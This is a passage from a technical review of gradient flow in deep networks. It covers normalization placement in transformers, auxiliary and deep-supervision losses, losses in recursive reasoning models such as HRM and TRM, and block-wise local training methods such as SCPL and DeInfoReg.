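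A network that gives the same output at every position can do no better than predict each token by its frequency in the training text. The collapsed models' loss stayed close to what this strategy would give. Marchenko and colleagues' failed models also all settled at a loss between 7.37 and 7.41, well below the 10.8 expected from guessing evenly among their 49,152 tokens. These losses would fit the same kind of collapse, although the team measured gradients rather than the similarity of tokens.

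In *SpanNorm*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 24-layer post-norm model at three learning rates. At the lowest, 0.00008, the gradients were markedly smaller in the early layers. At the higher rates, the model collapsed, and the gradients were close to zero in every layer but the last. Extreme vanishing thus seems to be a feature of collapsed models, and a post-norm network can train despite a milder imbalance.

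This account is better at explaining why a collapsed network does not recover than why the collapse begins. Wang, Han and colleagues say they do not know what triggers the sudden rise in similarity at a particular step.

### Are unequal gradients the cause of unstable training?

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers*, had already argued that unequal gradients are not the root cause. They studied translation models, in which an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation while attending to the encoder's output. The pre-norm model converged in all 15 combinations of training settings, while the post-norm model diverged in seven. Post-norm did better in seven of the eight where both converged.

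Under simplifying assumptions, Liu and colleagues proved that gradients do not shrink in an untrained post-norm encoder. Consistent with this, measurements on 18-layer models found vanishing gradients only in post-norm decoders. Most of the shrinkage occurred in the sublayers that attend to the encoder. In these sublayers, the decoder's vectors determine only the attention weights, while the averaged values come from the encoder, so little of the gradient reaches the decoder's earlier layers.

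Liu and colleagues removed the vanishing gradients from a transformer by combining a post-norm encoder with a pre-norm decoder, but training still diverged. It converged only when both parts used pre-norm. Adam largely cancels differences in gradient scale, and they also found that it produced updates of similar size in all layers of a pre-norm encoder, even though the encoder's gradients were uneven.

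They blamed an amplification effect instead. In an untrained post-norm network, each sublayer contributes about half the variance of its own output. In a pre-norm network, sublayer $k$ contributes only about $1/k$, because the output also contains everything that earlier sublayers have added. A small random change to all the weights then shifts the network's final output by an amount proportional to the sum of these shares:

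$$\text{post-norm:}\;\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \tfrac12 = \tfrac{K}{2}, \qquad\qquad \text{pre-norm:}\;\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \tfrac1k \approx \ln K + 0.58.$$

For the 96 sublayers of a 48-layer network, the sums are 48 for post-norm and about 5 for pre-norm. Measured shifts matched these growth patterns closely when the weight changes were random and less closely when they were actual Adam updates, which shifted the post-norm output several orders of magnitude more than the pre-norm output. Liu and colleagues concluded that each training step disturbs a deep post-norm network too much. Their remedy, Admin, makes each layer depend less on its sublayer's output at the start of training. They used it to train a 72-layer post-norm translation model.

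In *B2T Connection*, Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2022) still attribute unstable post-norm training to vanishing gradients caused by the normalization layers.

Later evidence supports Liu and colleagues' account of how training begins to fail. Wang, Han and colleagues trained a model successfully at one learning rate, but the same design collapsed at a slightly higher one. The learning rate cannot affect the gradient imbalance at the start of training, but it does change the size of the updates, which suggests that update size matters. Pre-norm language models also train well even though their gradients differ severalfold between layers.

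The argument that Adam evens out the updates does not apply to a collapsed network. Marchenko and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam, and their post-norm models stayed stuck. Adam's correction is weaker for extremely small gradients and does not make their direction more informative. So severe vanishing can keep a network from recovering even if something else caused the collapse.

### Why the last layers of pre-norm models add little

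The unobstructed skip route that protects the gradients in a pre-norm network also weakens its later layers. As in residual networks with batch normalization, the sum on the skip route grows with depth. If the initial vector and all sublayer outputs have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, the normalization at sublayer $k$ divides by $\sqrt{k}$. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out that to overwrite the accumulated sum, a late layer would need an output with about the same norm.

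The squared error signal also grows as it did in those residual networks, by a factor of about $1 + 1/k$ at sublayer $k$. Over the 48 sublayers of a 24-layer transformer,

$$\prod_{k=1}^{48}\left(1 + \frac1k\right) = 49,$$

so the error signal is about seven times as long at the bottom as at the top. This is similar to the eightfold difference that Marchenko and colleagues measured, but the match is only rough, since the estimate assumes an untrained network that runs once.

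Most of the growth happens near the input. In the last sublayers, the factor is close to 1 and each sublayer's Jacobian is close to the identity matrix. These layers pass vectors on almost unchanged. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) named the problem in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) confirms it in experiments with pre-norm models of different depths. In the deeper models, individual layers were less useful and more redundant.

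How much this hurts performance depends on what else changes with depth. *SiameseNorm* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) kept the number of parameters at about 390 million, so deeper models were narrower. Its pre-norm models did best at 17 layers, about as well at 33, and clearly worse at 80. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), pre-norm models kept improving up to 256 layers and became worse only at 512.

Two early remedies were meant to balance the layers. Li, Yin and Liu proposed Mix-LN in 2024, which uses post-norm in the lower layers and pre-norm in the upper ones. LayerNorm Scaling, from Sun and colleagues, keeps pre-norm but divides the normalized input of layer $\ell$ by $\sqrt\ell$, which slows the growth of the sum. Wang, Li and colleagues retested both in language models with 5 billion parameters and 64 layers, trained on 200 billion tokens. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks was 64.1% for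 pre-norm, 64.6% for Mix-LN and 60.2% for LayerNorm Scaling. Mix-LN's lead over pre-norm was larger in a 128-layer model, at 66.0% to 64.4%.

The poor result for LayerNorm Scaling came from one set of training settings, but other studies also cast doubt on the method. *IMU-1* (2026), which describes a small language model that uses it, suggests that its benefit may grow with depth, but in *LayerRoPE*'s tests, models with LayerNorm Scaling became worse beyond 96 layers, and tuning the learning rate did not prevent this. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) skipped individual layers and found that LayerNorm Scaling concentrated the computation in earlier layers instead of making better use of later ones.

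A simple calculation suggests why. If a layer's output is proportional to its input, layer $\ell$ now contributes a variance of $1/\ell$ instead of 1. Over 48 layers, the total variance falls from 48 to about 4.5. But the last layer's contribution falls even more, from 1 to $1/48$, so its share of the total drops from 2.1% to 0.5%. At initialization, the method therefore limits the size of the sum but further reduces the last layers' share of it, and they would have to learn larger weights to compensate.

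### New designs from 2026

Several recent designs are meant to normalize the main route, as post-norm does, without losing the gradient. Two of them, SpanNorm and Keel, change how much signal the skip path passes on. The table compares them with post-norm and pre-norm, assuming 24 layers and sublayer outputs of variance 1.

| Design | Factor on the skip path per layer | Signal left after 24 layers |
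|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | 0.5 | 0.00000006 |
| SpanNorm | 0.71 | 0.0002 |
| Keel | 0.9996 | 0.99 |
| Pre-norm | 1 | 1 |

SpanNorm adds the feed-forward sublayer's output to the layer's input, rather than to the normalized result of the attention sublayer. The skip path then crosses one normalization per layer instead of two. In the 64-layer test, SpanNorm scored 66.6% and pre-norm 64.1%, while post-norm failed to train. With 128 layers and 6.5 billion parameters, SpanNorm scored 68.4% and pre-norm 64.4%.

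Even with the shorter gradient path, a 24-layer SpanNorm model with an ordinary initialization collapsed, and gradients vanished in its first layers. Wang, Li and colleagues therefore divide the initial variance of each sublayer's output weights by the number of layers, $L$. Each normalization then divides by only about $\sqrt{1 + 1/L}$, which made training stable at 48 layers.

They used this initialization for the post-norm models too. By the same calculation, the skip path in those models keeps about $1/e$, or 37%, of its signal after $2L$ normalizations. The 64-layer post-norm model still failed, so damping on the skip path at the start of training cannot explain the failure. This again supports Liu and colleagues.

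Chen and Wei's design, Keel, multiplies the skip connection by a constant $\alpha$ before the normalization and adds another normalization at the sublayer's input:

$$h_k = N\big(\alpha\, h_{k-1} + F_k(N(h_{k-1}))\big), \qquad \text{factor on the skip path} = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+1}}.$$

Keel sets $\alpha$ to the number of sublayers, which keeps the total loss of signal small at any depth. It trained with more than 1,000 sublayers, or about 500 layers, and outperformed pre-norm at every depth tested.

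Chen and Wei attribute Keel's success to the preserved gradient, but the change also weakens the amplification effect. With 48 sublayers and $\alpha = 48$, each sublayer initially contributes only about 1/2,300 of the variance of its output, instead of half, so a training step disturbs the network much less. Keel's success is therefore consistent with both explanations of post-norm's instability. The same is true of the scaling scheme in *Transformers Get Stable* (Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues, 2024), which keeps both activations and gradients at a constant size and made 1,000-layer models trainable.

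SiameseNorm keeps two versions of each vector and adds every sublayer's output $O_k$ to both:

$$O_k = F_k\big(X_{k-1} + N(Y_{k-1})\big), \qquad X_k = N(X_{k-1} + O_k), \qquad Y_k = Y_{k-1} + O_k.$$

The gradient can pass through the $Y$ version without being damped. The $X$ version stays at a constant size, so late layers can still change it substantially. Li, Han and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens at three learning rates. The table gives the models' perplexity, which measures prediction error (lower is better).

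| Design | Learning rate 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | 12.61 | diverged | not reported |
| SpanNorm | 11.00 | 10.86 | diverged |
| Pre-norm | 11.21 | 10.84 | 10.89 |
| SiameseNorm | 10.57 | 10.43 | 10.48 |

SpanNorm's advantage over pre-norm disappeared at the middle learning rate, so comparisons at a single rate can mislead. Plain post-norm did worse than pre-norm even at the learning rate where it trained successfully, unlike in Liu and colleagues' translation experiments. *KiteNorm*, another recent proposal, likewise reports that existing post-norm methods do not beat strong pre-norm models in its tests on current types of language models.

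SiameseNorm's perplexity advantage over pre-norm grew with depth, from 1.3 points at 10 layers to 2.0 at 80. Removing a layer from the trained model also did more damage than in a pre-norm model, which suggests that its layers contribute more. Yet after warmup, the overall gradient norms of both designs stayed below 0.5 and did not reflect the difference in performance.

The order in which layers enter training also matters. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs*, trained nine-layer models to imitate a larger one. When they trained all nine layers together, pre-norm and post-norm reached almost the same loss, 2.7603 and 2.7607. When they started with three layers and added three more at the top in each of two later phases, pre-norm reached 2.7658 and post-norm 2.7330. Training the complete post-norm model for longer, with at least as much computation,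 did not match the grown version.

Bypassing the last three layers of the grown pre-norm model raised its loss by 0.02, compared with 2.38 for the post-norm model. Part of the post-norm increase may come from removing the normalization layers on the main route along with the sublayers. Still, the last three pre-norm layers had learned to do almost nothing, even though they were closest to the loss and had the shortest gradient paths.

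Growing a pre-norm model may not always waste its last layers. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* found that pre-norm models of up to 1.7 billion parameters made more use of their depth when layers were added during training. Ren and colleagues' models were much shallower, learned from a teacher model and received randomly initialized layers at the top. Each of their main results comes from one random seed.

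## Extra losses at intermediate layers

An auxiliary loss gives the early layers a second, shorter gradient path and keeps the path from the output. Engineers attach a small network, the auxiliary head, to an intermediate layer, train it to predict the same target as the output, and usually discard it after training. Researchers call this deep supervision if the gradient of the final loss still reaches every layer. Each early layer then receives the sum of two gradients, which can differ in size and direction.

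### Adding a short path to a long one

Suppose a network of $L$ layers has one auxiliary head after layer $m$, and the head's loss $E_m$ enters the total with weight $\alpha$, so that $E = E_{\text{final}} + \alpha E_m$. Write $s_m$ for the derivative of $E_m$ with respect to the activations of layer $m$, which backpropagation computes through the head. The error signal at a layer $\ell$ below the head is

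$$g_\ell = \underbrace{J_{\ell+1}^\top \cdots J_L^\top\, g_L}_{\text{final loss, } L-\ell \text{ layers}} \;+\; \underbrace{\alpha\, J_{\ell+1}^\top \cdots J_m^\top\, s_m}_{\text{auxiliary loss, } m-\ell \text{ layers}}.$$

Layers above the head receive only the first term. Each further head adds another short term for the layers below it.

Both terms pass through the layers between $\ell$ and $m$, so their relative size depends only on the layers above the head. If every layer multiplies the signal's length by $c$, and $g_L$ and $s_m$ both have length 1, the auxiliary term is $\alpha / c^{L-m}$ times as long as the final one. The table gives the signals at layer 1 of a 20-layer network with a head after layer 4 and $\alpha = 0.3$.

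| Factor per layer | From the final loss | From the auxiliary loss | Auxiliary relative to final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000002 | 0.04 | 20,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.014 | 0.15 | 10.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

At a factor of 0.5, the first four layers train almost entirely on the auxiliary loss. Adam does not correct this, because it rescales the sum of the two gradient terms and leaves their proportions unchanged.

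The gradients of the two losses may also point in different directions. Let $a$ and $b$ be the lengths of the final and auxiliary parts of a layer's weight gradient, and $\rho$ the cosine of the angle between them. A small gradient step on that layer lowers the final loss only if $a^2 + ab\rho > 0$, that is, if $\rho > -a/b$. When the auxiliary part is 10.7 times as long as the final part, the step raises the final loss if the cosine is below about −0.09. When it is 0.3 times as long, the step lowers the final loss at any angle.

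### Side classifiers in image networks

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2014), in *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, attached a simple classifier to every hidden layer of a convolutional network. They wanted to relieve vanishing gradients and to make the hidden features better at telling the classes apart. Their objective has the form

$$E = E_{\text{final}} + \sum_{m} \alpha_m \max(0,\; E_m - \gamma),$$

where $E_m$ is the classifier's loss plus a penalty on its weights. Once $E_m$ falls below the threshold $\gamma$, its gradient becomes zero and the layers below train only on the losses above. Lee and colleagues could also shrink $\alpha_m$ over time, and the extra terms often disappeared during training.

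On MNIST, the extra losses lowered the test error from 0.50% to 0.39% with one type of classifier and from 0.56% to 0.51% with another, which is 11 and 5 fewer misclassified digits out of 10,000. The ordinary network had reached a training error near zero, so vanishing gradients had not kept it from fitting the training data. Lee and colleagues describe the extra losses as an unusual kind of regularization, meaning a constraint that improves performance on new data. They also report faster convergence, especially with few training examples.

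Their mathematical argument for faster convergence assumes that the final and auxiliary losses are strongly convex near a common optimum, which rules out a lasting conflict between them. *Beyond the Final Layer*, a 2025 retrospective talk by the same researchers, adds that deep supervision gave larger gradients on MNIST without a higher learning rate. An added loss would usually enlarge gradients even in a network where they don't vanish. The researchers now regard deep supervision mainly as a regularizer in fairly shallow networks and as a remedy for vanishing gradients in deeper ones.

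GoogLeNet, a 22-layer entry in the 2014 ImageNet competition, had two side classifiers, after its 9th and 15th layers. Each was a small convolutional network whose loss had a weight of 0.3. In *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues were concerned about getting gradients back through so many layers. Since shallower networks already classified images well, they expected the middle layers to contain features that a classifier could use. But in later control experiments, the side classifiers had an effect of only about 0.5%, and one of them was enough to achieve it.

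Wang, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision*, decided where to place heads by measuring gradients. They trained a network for 10 to 50 steps with only the final loss, plotted each layer's mean gradient, and attached a head where it fell below $10^{-7}$. In a network with eight convolutional layers, this happened at the fourth. In a network with 13, the gradients decayed every three to four layers, so the researchers placed heads after the 4th, 7th and 10th. The heads made the gradients in the early layers clearly larger.

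The deeply supervised eight-layer network misclassified 33.8% of the ImageNet validation images, compared with 34.7% for the same network without a head. On Places, a collection of scene photographs, its test accuracy was 55.7%, compared with 53.8% without a head. But the comparison network started from the weights of a trained five-layer network, so the experiment compares two ways of making a deep network easier to train. Wang, Lee and colleagues did not report how well the eight-layer network learned from random weights without a head, and they reported no comparison network for the 13-layer one.

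The vanishing they measured was probably due in large part to their initialization. They drew the weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, which He and colleagues had blamed for stalled training in deep image networks. Larger initial weights might have removed much of the problem. The threshold of $10^{-7}$ is also hard to apply to other networks because it depends on the scale of the loss.

The head mattered mostly at the beginning of training. Its weight started at 0.3, and after each epoch $t$ of $N$ (one epoch is a pass through the training data), the rule multiplied it by $1 - t/N$. In the 65-epoch ImageNet run, the weight was below 0.01 by epoch 20, so the early layers depended almost entirely on the final loss for most of training.

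*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) compared training with and without a side classifier in a 42-layer successor of GoogLeNet, now known as Inception-v3. The training curves were almost identical until both networks had reached high accuracy, and the network with the side classifier became slightly more accurate only near the end. If side classifiers worked by delivering gradients to layers that lacked them, they should have sped up early training most. Removing the lower of GoogLeNet's two side classifiers also did no harm, although that classifier had the shorter path to the first layers.

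They concluded that their original explanation was "most likely misplaced" and that side classifiers act as regularizers. As support, they report that the main classifier improved when the side branch contained batch normalization or dropout, with batch normalization raising accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. This evidence for regularization is indirect, but the lack of an early speed-up in training is strong evidence against the gradient explanation for this network. The gradient explanation could still hold for a badly initialized network like the one Wang, Lee and colleagues trained.

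The design of the head also affects the result. *Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* (2020) warns that attaching simple classifiers to hidden layers can reduce the accuracy of very deep convolutional networks. Wang, Lee and colleagues had found that, because features near the input are noisy, their heads needed a convolutional layer and several fully connected layers to work well. A larger head can do more of the classification itself, which puts less pressure on the early layers to separate the classes.

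### A theorem about searching a graph

*Emergence of Frontier Superposition* (Gu and Fu, 2026) makes the strongest recent theoretical claim for intermediate losses. The task is to find which nodes of a random directed graph are reachable from a starting node in $D$ steps. The graph has $n$ nodes, and each possible edge exists with probability $p$, so a node has about $np$ outgoing edges. Each layer of a transformer-like network with $D$ layers should add one step of the search.

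The network stores the set of nodes reached so far as a single vector. If $u_v$ is the vector for node $v$, the ideal state after $c$ steps is the equal mixture

$$z_c^* = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k_c}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v,$$

where $V_c$ is the set of reached nodes and $k_c$ its size. This is the "superposition" of the title. Direct supervision compares every layer's state with its ideal state, while end-to-end training compares only the last one.

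Gu and Fu's result concerns $\gamma_c$, a weight that determines how sharply layer $c$ focuses its attention on edges leaving the current set. Counting layers from 0, they state that

$$\left|\frac{\partial E_{\text{end}}}{\partial \gamma_c}\right| = O\!\left((np)^{-(D-c-2)/2}\right) \left|\frac{\partial E_c}{\partial \gamma_c}\right|,$$

where $E_c$ is the direct loss for that layer's state. The end-to-end gradient shrinks by $1/\sqrt{np}$ for each remaining layer. With four outgoing edges per node, the factor is one half, and in a 12-layer network the first layer's gradient is about a thousandth of the direct one. Direct supervision avoids this loss because each layer has its own target.

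The network's normalization can produce the same rate. The ideal state of $k_c$ nodes has length 1 and gives each node a coefficient of $1/\sqrt{k_c}$. Adding the newly reached nodes with equal coefficients raises the squared length to $k_{c+1}/k_c$, or about $np$. The layer then divides the sum by its length, about $\sqrt{np}$, which shrinks the error signal on the skip path by the same factor, as in a post-norm transformer. Most current language models are pre-norm and would not have this damping, so the result does not carry over to them.

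The published proof takes a different approach, splitting each layer's Jacobian into a skip part and an attention part. When it multiplies the layers together, however, it bounds only the attention part, so it does not show how much signal the skip path preserves. The calculation above suggests that the rate is correct near the ideal states, but it does not cover the start of training, when the states are far from ideal.

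Gu and Fu also assume the following:

- The graph is sparse and large enough that the search almost never reaches the same node twice, which requires $(np)^D$ to be well below $n$.
- The node vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, and the network is wide enough to keep the reached nodes apart.
- Training follows the exact average gradient in infinitely small steps, from a starting point near a symmetric solution and with a sufficiently strong initial signal.
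- An earlier part of the network already copies the information about edges perfectly.

Two of the conditions conflict. The main theorem requires $np$ to grow at least in proportion to $\log n$, while the appendix keeps $np$ constant as the graph grows.

The experiments are too small to test the rate, because for three layers the formula predicts shrinkage only at layer 0, by a single factor of $\sqrt{np}$. With three layers and 50 nodes, the last state's cosine similarity to its ideal was about 0.7 under direct supervision and 0.36 under end-to-end training. Gu and Fu report that theory and measurement agree to within 0.02, but their abstract and main text differ on which numbers are predicted and which are measured. According to the main text, the prediction also uses a value taken from the trained network.

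In a four-layer test, the last layer's attention weight reached 3.47 with end-to-end training and 16.72 with direct supervision. The formula predicts no shrinkage at the last layer, so that layer probably learned poorly in end-to-end training because it received poor states from the layers below. The test also used $np = 4$, so $(np)^D$ was 256 in a graph of only 50 nodes, far outside the sparse regime.

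Direct supervision here requires knowing what every layer should compute, which an ordinary search algorithm can supply. Nobody knows what the fourth layer of an image classifier should compute, so GoogLeNet's side classifiers were trained on the final labels. The theorem therefore supports intermediate losses with correct intermediate targets, but it doesn't show that early layers learn the right computation from a loss on the final answer.

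### Losses on every pass through a loop

A network that runs the same layers repeatedly can produce an answer, and therefore a loss, after every pass. The looped language models of Marchenko and colleagues have a learned gate that assigns a probability $p_t$ to stopping after pass $t$, and the training loss is $\sum_t p_t E_t$, where $E_t$ is the loss after pass $t$. In runs without learning-rate warmup, the gate soon put almost all the probability on the first pass. The later passes then received almost no gradient, and the model trained like an ordinary transformer. The problem did not show up in the language-modeling loss.

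Warmup prevented this collapse when combined with a stronger penalty on uneven gates. For models converted from ordinary transformers, 5% of the total weight was also split equally among all passes. This matters because a short gradient path helps little if the loss at its end has almost no weight. With three passes, each keeps a weight of at least 0.0167, however low its stopping probability.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses losses in a loop to avoid long gradient paths altogether. Its model, HRM, has 27 million parameters and solves puzzles with two modules. One updates its state often, and the other only after several of those updates. A group of updates forms a segment, which ends with an answer, a loss and a weight update. The next segment starts from the resulting state but treats it as a constant, so no gradient crosses between segments. The paper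 calls this deep supervision, though the last loss does not send a gradient through the whole computation. Because all segments share their weights, every weight still receives a gradient from every loss.

Within a segment, HRM's gradient passes only through the last update of each module. Backpropagating through all the updates would require storing every intermediate state. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) adds that doing this from every segment's loss would make computation grow with the square of the number of segments, while HRM's computation grows linearly.

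Guan Wang and colleagues justify the shortcut with a result about fixed points, states that a further update leaves unchanged. If the update $F$ has reached a fixed point $z^*$ and its Jacobian there is $J$, the exact derivative with respect to the weights $\theta$ is

$$\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial \theta} = (I - J)^{-1}\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta} = (I + J + J^2 + \cdots)\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}.$$

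Each power of $J$ corresponds to a gradient path through one more update, and HRM keeps only the first term, $I$. If the state were a single number and $J$ were 0.2, the exact factor would be 1.25, so using 1 would lose 20% of the gradient. If $J$ were 0.9, the exact factor would be 10, and using 1 would lose 90%. With many dimensions, the gradient's direction can also be wrong. The approximation is therefore good only if long paths carry little gradient.

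In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) objects that HRM probably never reaches a fixed point. In HRM's experiments, a segment has only six module updates, and the plots offered as evidence of convergence show states still changing after many more. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses a single two-layer network with two states, a provisional answer and a working state. One recursion updates the working state six times and then the answer once. Each supervision step runs three recursions, the first two without gradients, and backpropagates through all seven network calls of the third.

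On Sudoku-Extreme, a set of hard puzzles with 1,000 training examples, TRM solved 87.4% of about 423,000 test puzzles. With HRM's one-step gradient and the same forward computation, it solved 56.5%, close to HRM's 55.0%. This was the largest drop from any of the seven changes tested. TRM also did better than HRM on hard mazes (85.3% versus 74.5%) and on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles (44.6% versus 40.3%), but the two models differ in many other ways, so only the two TRM results on Sudoku isolate the effect of the gradient path.

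A longer path was not always better. In these versions of TRM, both the number of recursions and their length vary:

| Recursions per supervision step | Network calls with gradient | Sudoku-Extreme accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 63.2% |
| 2 | 5 | 81.9% |
| 3 | 7 | 87.4% |
| 4 | 9 | 84.2% |
| 6 | 7 | 85.8% |

The forward computation grows along with the gradient path in most of these rows, so the table does not isolate the effect of either. Recursions longer than these ran out of memory.

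The longer gradient path probably worked better because an early update often helps only several updates later. Suppose one call to the network works out which digits could fit in a cell, and a later call uses this to fill in another cell. A gradient through only the last working-state update and the answer update doesn't reach the first call, so training reinforces only changes that improve the answer immediately. Backpropagating through the whole recursion also reinforces preparatory work that later calls use. Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried backpropagating through only the last four of the seven calls and found no benefit, which would fit this explanation if much of the preparatory work happens in the first three.

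Like other recurrent networks, TRM uses the same weights in every call, so even the one-step gradient trains all of them. Lengthening the gradient path therefore mattered more for the information in the gradient than for whether it reached the weights.

TRM still cuts most of the gradient path. At test time it runs 16 supervision steps of 21 calls each, or 672 layers, but no training gradient crosses more than 14. The repeated losses seem to make up for much of this. Jolicoeur-Martineau cites an analysis of HRM by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks. In that analysis, going from one supervision step to several raised accuracy from 19% to 39%, while the recursion within each step added only about three points. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) also finds that repeated supervision is a main driver of performance on Sudoku-Extreme and ARC-AGI-1. Each additional step also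 gives the model more time to revise its answer, so the gain does not come from short gradient paths alone.

Later work has improved the results without lengthening the gradient path. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) retuned TRM to 88.3% on Sudoku-Extreme, then replaced its two states with a single state that has fast-changing and slow-changing parts. Their model reached about 92% with gradients through the same seven calls. They also list a successor that reaches 99.9% by gradually removing noise from a candidate solution.

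## Cutting the network into separately trained blocks

Deep supervision gives the early layers short gradient paths but keeps the long one from the output, which local training removes. Local training splits the network into blocks, gives each block its own loss and lets no gradient pass between them, so gradient paths stay short however deep the network is. DeInfoReg, a recent example, kept its accuracy in stacks so deep that networks trained with ordinary backpropagation did no better than guessing. Its developers attribute this to the shorter paths, but their experiment also changed the losses.

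### One training step, block by block

Suppose a network consists of $K$ blocks of several layers each. Let $F_k$ be the function that block $k$ computes, $A_k$ its auxiliary head and $t$ the target. In notation close to that of Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, the forward pass is

$$h_0 = x, \qquad h_k = F_k\big(\mathrm{sg}[h_{k-1}]\big), \qquad E_k = \text{loss}\big(A_k(h_k),\, t\big), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

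The last block uses the network's output layer as its head. The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ returns its input unchanged in the forward pass, but the backward pass treats its output as a constant. The PyTorch library provides it as `detach()`.

In each training step, the first block turns the input into activations, and its head makes a prediction from them. Backpropagation then runs from the local loss through the head and the block, stopping at the block's input. The optimizer updates the block and the head, and *MAN++* (2025) allows a separate learning rate for each. The second block receives the first block's activations as constants and goes through the same steps with its own head and loss.

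Programs usually add up the local losses and run backpropagation on the sum. This gives the same gradients as handling each loss separately, because the weights of block $k$ do not affect the losses of earlier blocks, and the stop-gradient blocks gradients from the losses of later ones. Those later losses still depend on the weights of block $k$, so local training does not follow the true gradient of the summed loss. With a single block, there is no boundary, and the method is the same as end-to-end training.

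For a block of $m$ layers with a head of $p$ layers, the longest gradient path crosses $m - 1 + p$ layers. Cutting a 40-layer network into ten equal blocks with two-layer heads shortens the longest path from 39 layers to 5. If each layer halves the gradient, 3% of it reaches the first layer, compared with about two parts in a trillion without the cuts. Adding more blocks of the same size does not lengthen the path. With only two blocks of 20 layers, the path would still cross 21 layers, and less than a millionth of the gradient would reach the first layer.

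In the three-unit network computed by hand earlier, each unit can be its own block, with half the squared difference between its activation and the target of 0 as its loss. The gradient of the first weight is then $0.731 \times 0.197 \times 2 = 0.288$, about 22 times the 0.0128 from the final loss. Gradient descent on either loss lowers the weight. But if the second weight were −0.8 instead of 0.8, the gradient from the final loss would be −0.0125, so descent on that loss would raise the first weight, while descent on the local loss would still lower it by the same amount as before.

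Much of the interest in local training is about speed. In end-to-end training, the first block cannot update until the error signal has passed back through all the later blocks, a delay known as backward locking. With local losses, the first block can start its backward pass while the second is still computing its output. In an idealized schedule for four blocks on four processors, this cuts a training step from 17 time units to 8.

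### Associated Learning and SCPL

DeInfoReg comes from a group at National Central University in Taiwan that had already developed two methods of local training. *Associated Learning* (Kao and Chen, 2019) folds the network in the middle, so that each block pairs a layer near the input with one near the output. One half of the block transforms the input's features, and the other encodes the target. A small "bridge" network then maps the transformed features to a prediction of the encoded target, and the local loss is the squared distance between the two. Each block also learns to recover its target from the encoding. To classify a new input, the network passes it through the feature layers, the last bridge and then the decoders. Most blocks receive only an encoded version of the label. Kao and Chen mainly wanted to remove backward locking.

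SCPL (Supervised Contrastive Parallel Learning) dates from a 2021 technical report, and Ho, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe it in full in *SCPL*. Within each batch, its local loss pulls together the representations of examples with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels.

Ho and colleagues compared both methods with a simpler one, Early Exit, in which each block's head predicts the label directly. The table gives test accuracy for sorting news items into four topics (AGNews) and for telling positive from negative film reviews (IMDB). The LSTM is a type of recurrent network.

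| Training method | AGNews, LSTM | AGNews, transformer | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 91.97% | 91.27% | 89.68% | 87.54% |
| Early Exit | 85.91% | 85.79% | 84.34% | 80.24% |
| Associated Learning | 91.53% | 91.17% | 86.41% | 85.65% |
| SCPL | 92.12% | 91.64% | 89.84% | 89.03% |

All three local methods keep gradients inside the blocks, yet Early Exit scores five to nine points below SCPL. Ho and colleagues suspect that fitting every block to the labels discards too much information about the input.

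Accuracy also depends on the head placed between a block's output and its loss. On CIFAR-10, a VGG-type convolutional network trained with SCPL reached 79.2% when the loss acted directly on a block's output, 90.4% with a linear head and 93.0% with a two-layer head. The shortest gradient path gave the lowest accuracy. A larger head can absorb some of the information loss, so the block's own output retains more information.

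Ho and colleagues also argue that the loss at the output encourages the whole network to keep the features the final task needs. But their pseudocode stops the gradient just before the output layer, so this loss trains only that layer.

### The losses in DeInfoReg

Huang, Lin and Chen (2025), in *DeInfoReg*, divide a network into modules, their word for gradient-isolated blocks. Each module has an encoder, which consists of the network's own layers, and a head made up of a projector and a classifier. The projector turns the encoder's output into a vector called an embedding. For a batch of $N$ examples with $d$-dimensional embeddings, the local loss has three terms:

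$$V = \frac1d \sum_{j=1}^{d} \max(0,\, \gamma - s_j), \qquad I = \frac1N \,\lVert S_{\text{labels}} - S_{\text{emb}} \rVert^2, \qquad R = \frac1d \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}_{ij}^2.$$

The variance loss $V$ keeps the embeddings from all becoming the same. It penalizes the $j$-th entry if its standard deviation over the batch, $s_j$, is below a threshold $\gamma$. The published pseudocode sets $\gamma$ to 1 and first scales each embedding to length 1. The entries then cannot all reach the threshold, so the penalty never falls to zero.

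The invariance loss $I$ uses the labels. The matrix $S_{\text{labels}}$ contains a 1 for each pair of examples with the same label and a 0 for every other pair, and $S_{\text{emb}}$ contains the cosine similarities of their embeddings. If a sports story and a business story have embeddings with a similarity of 0.5, the pair adds $0.5^2 = 0.25$ to the sum of squares. *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Lyu, Wu and Du, 2025) includes an earlier method with a very similar term in its comparison of local losses.

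The covariance loss $R$ penalizes correlations between different entries of the embedding, so that they do not duplicate each other.

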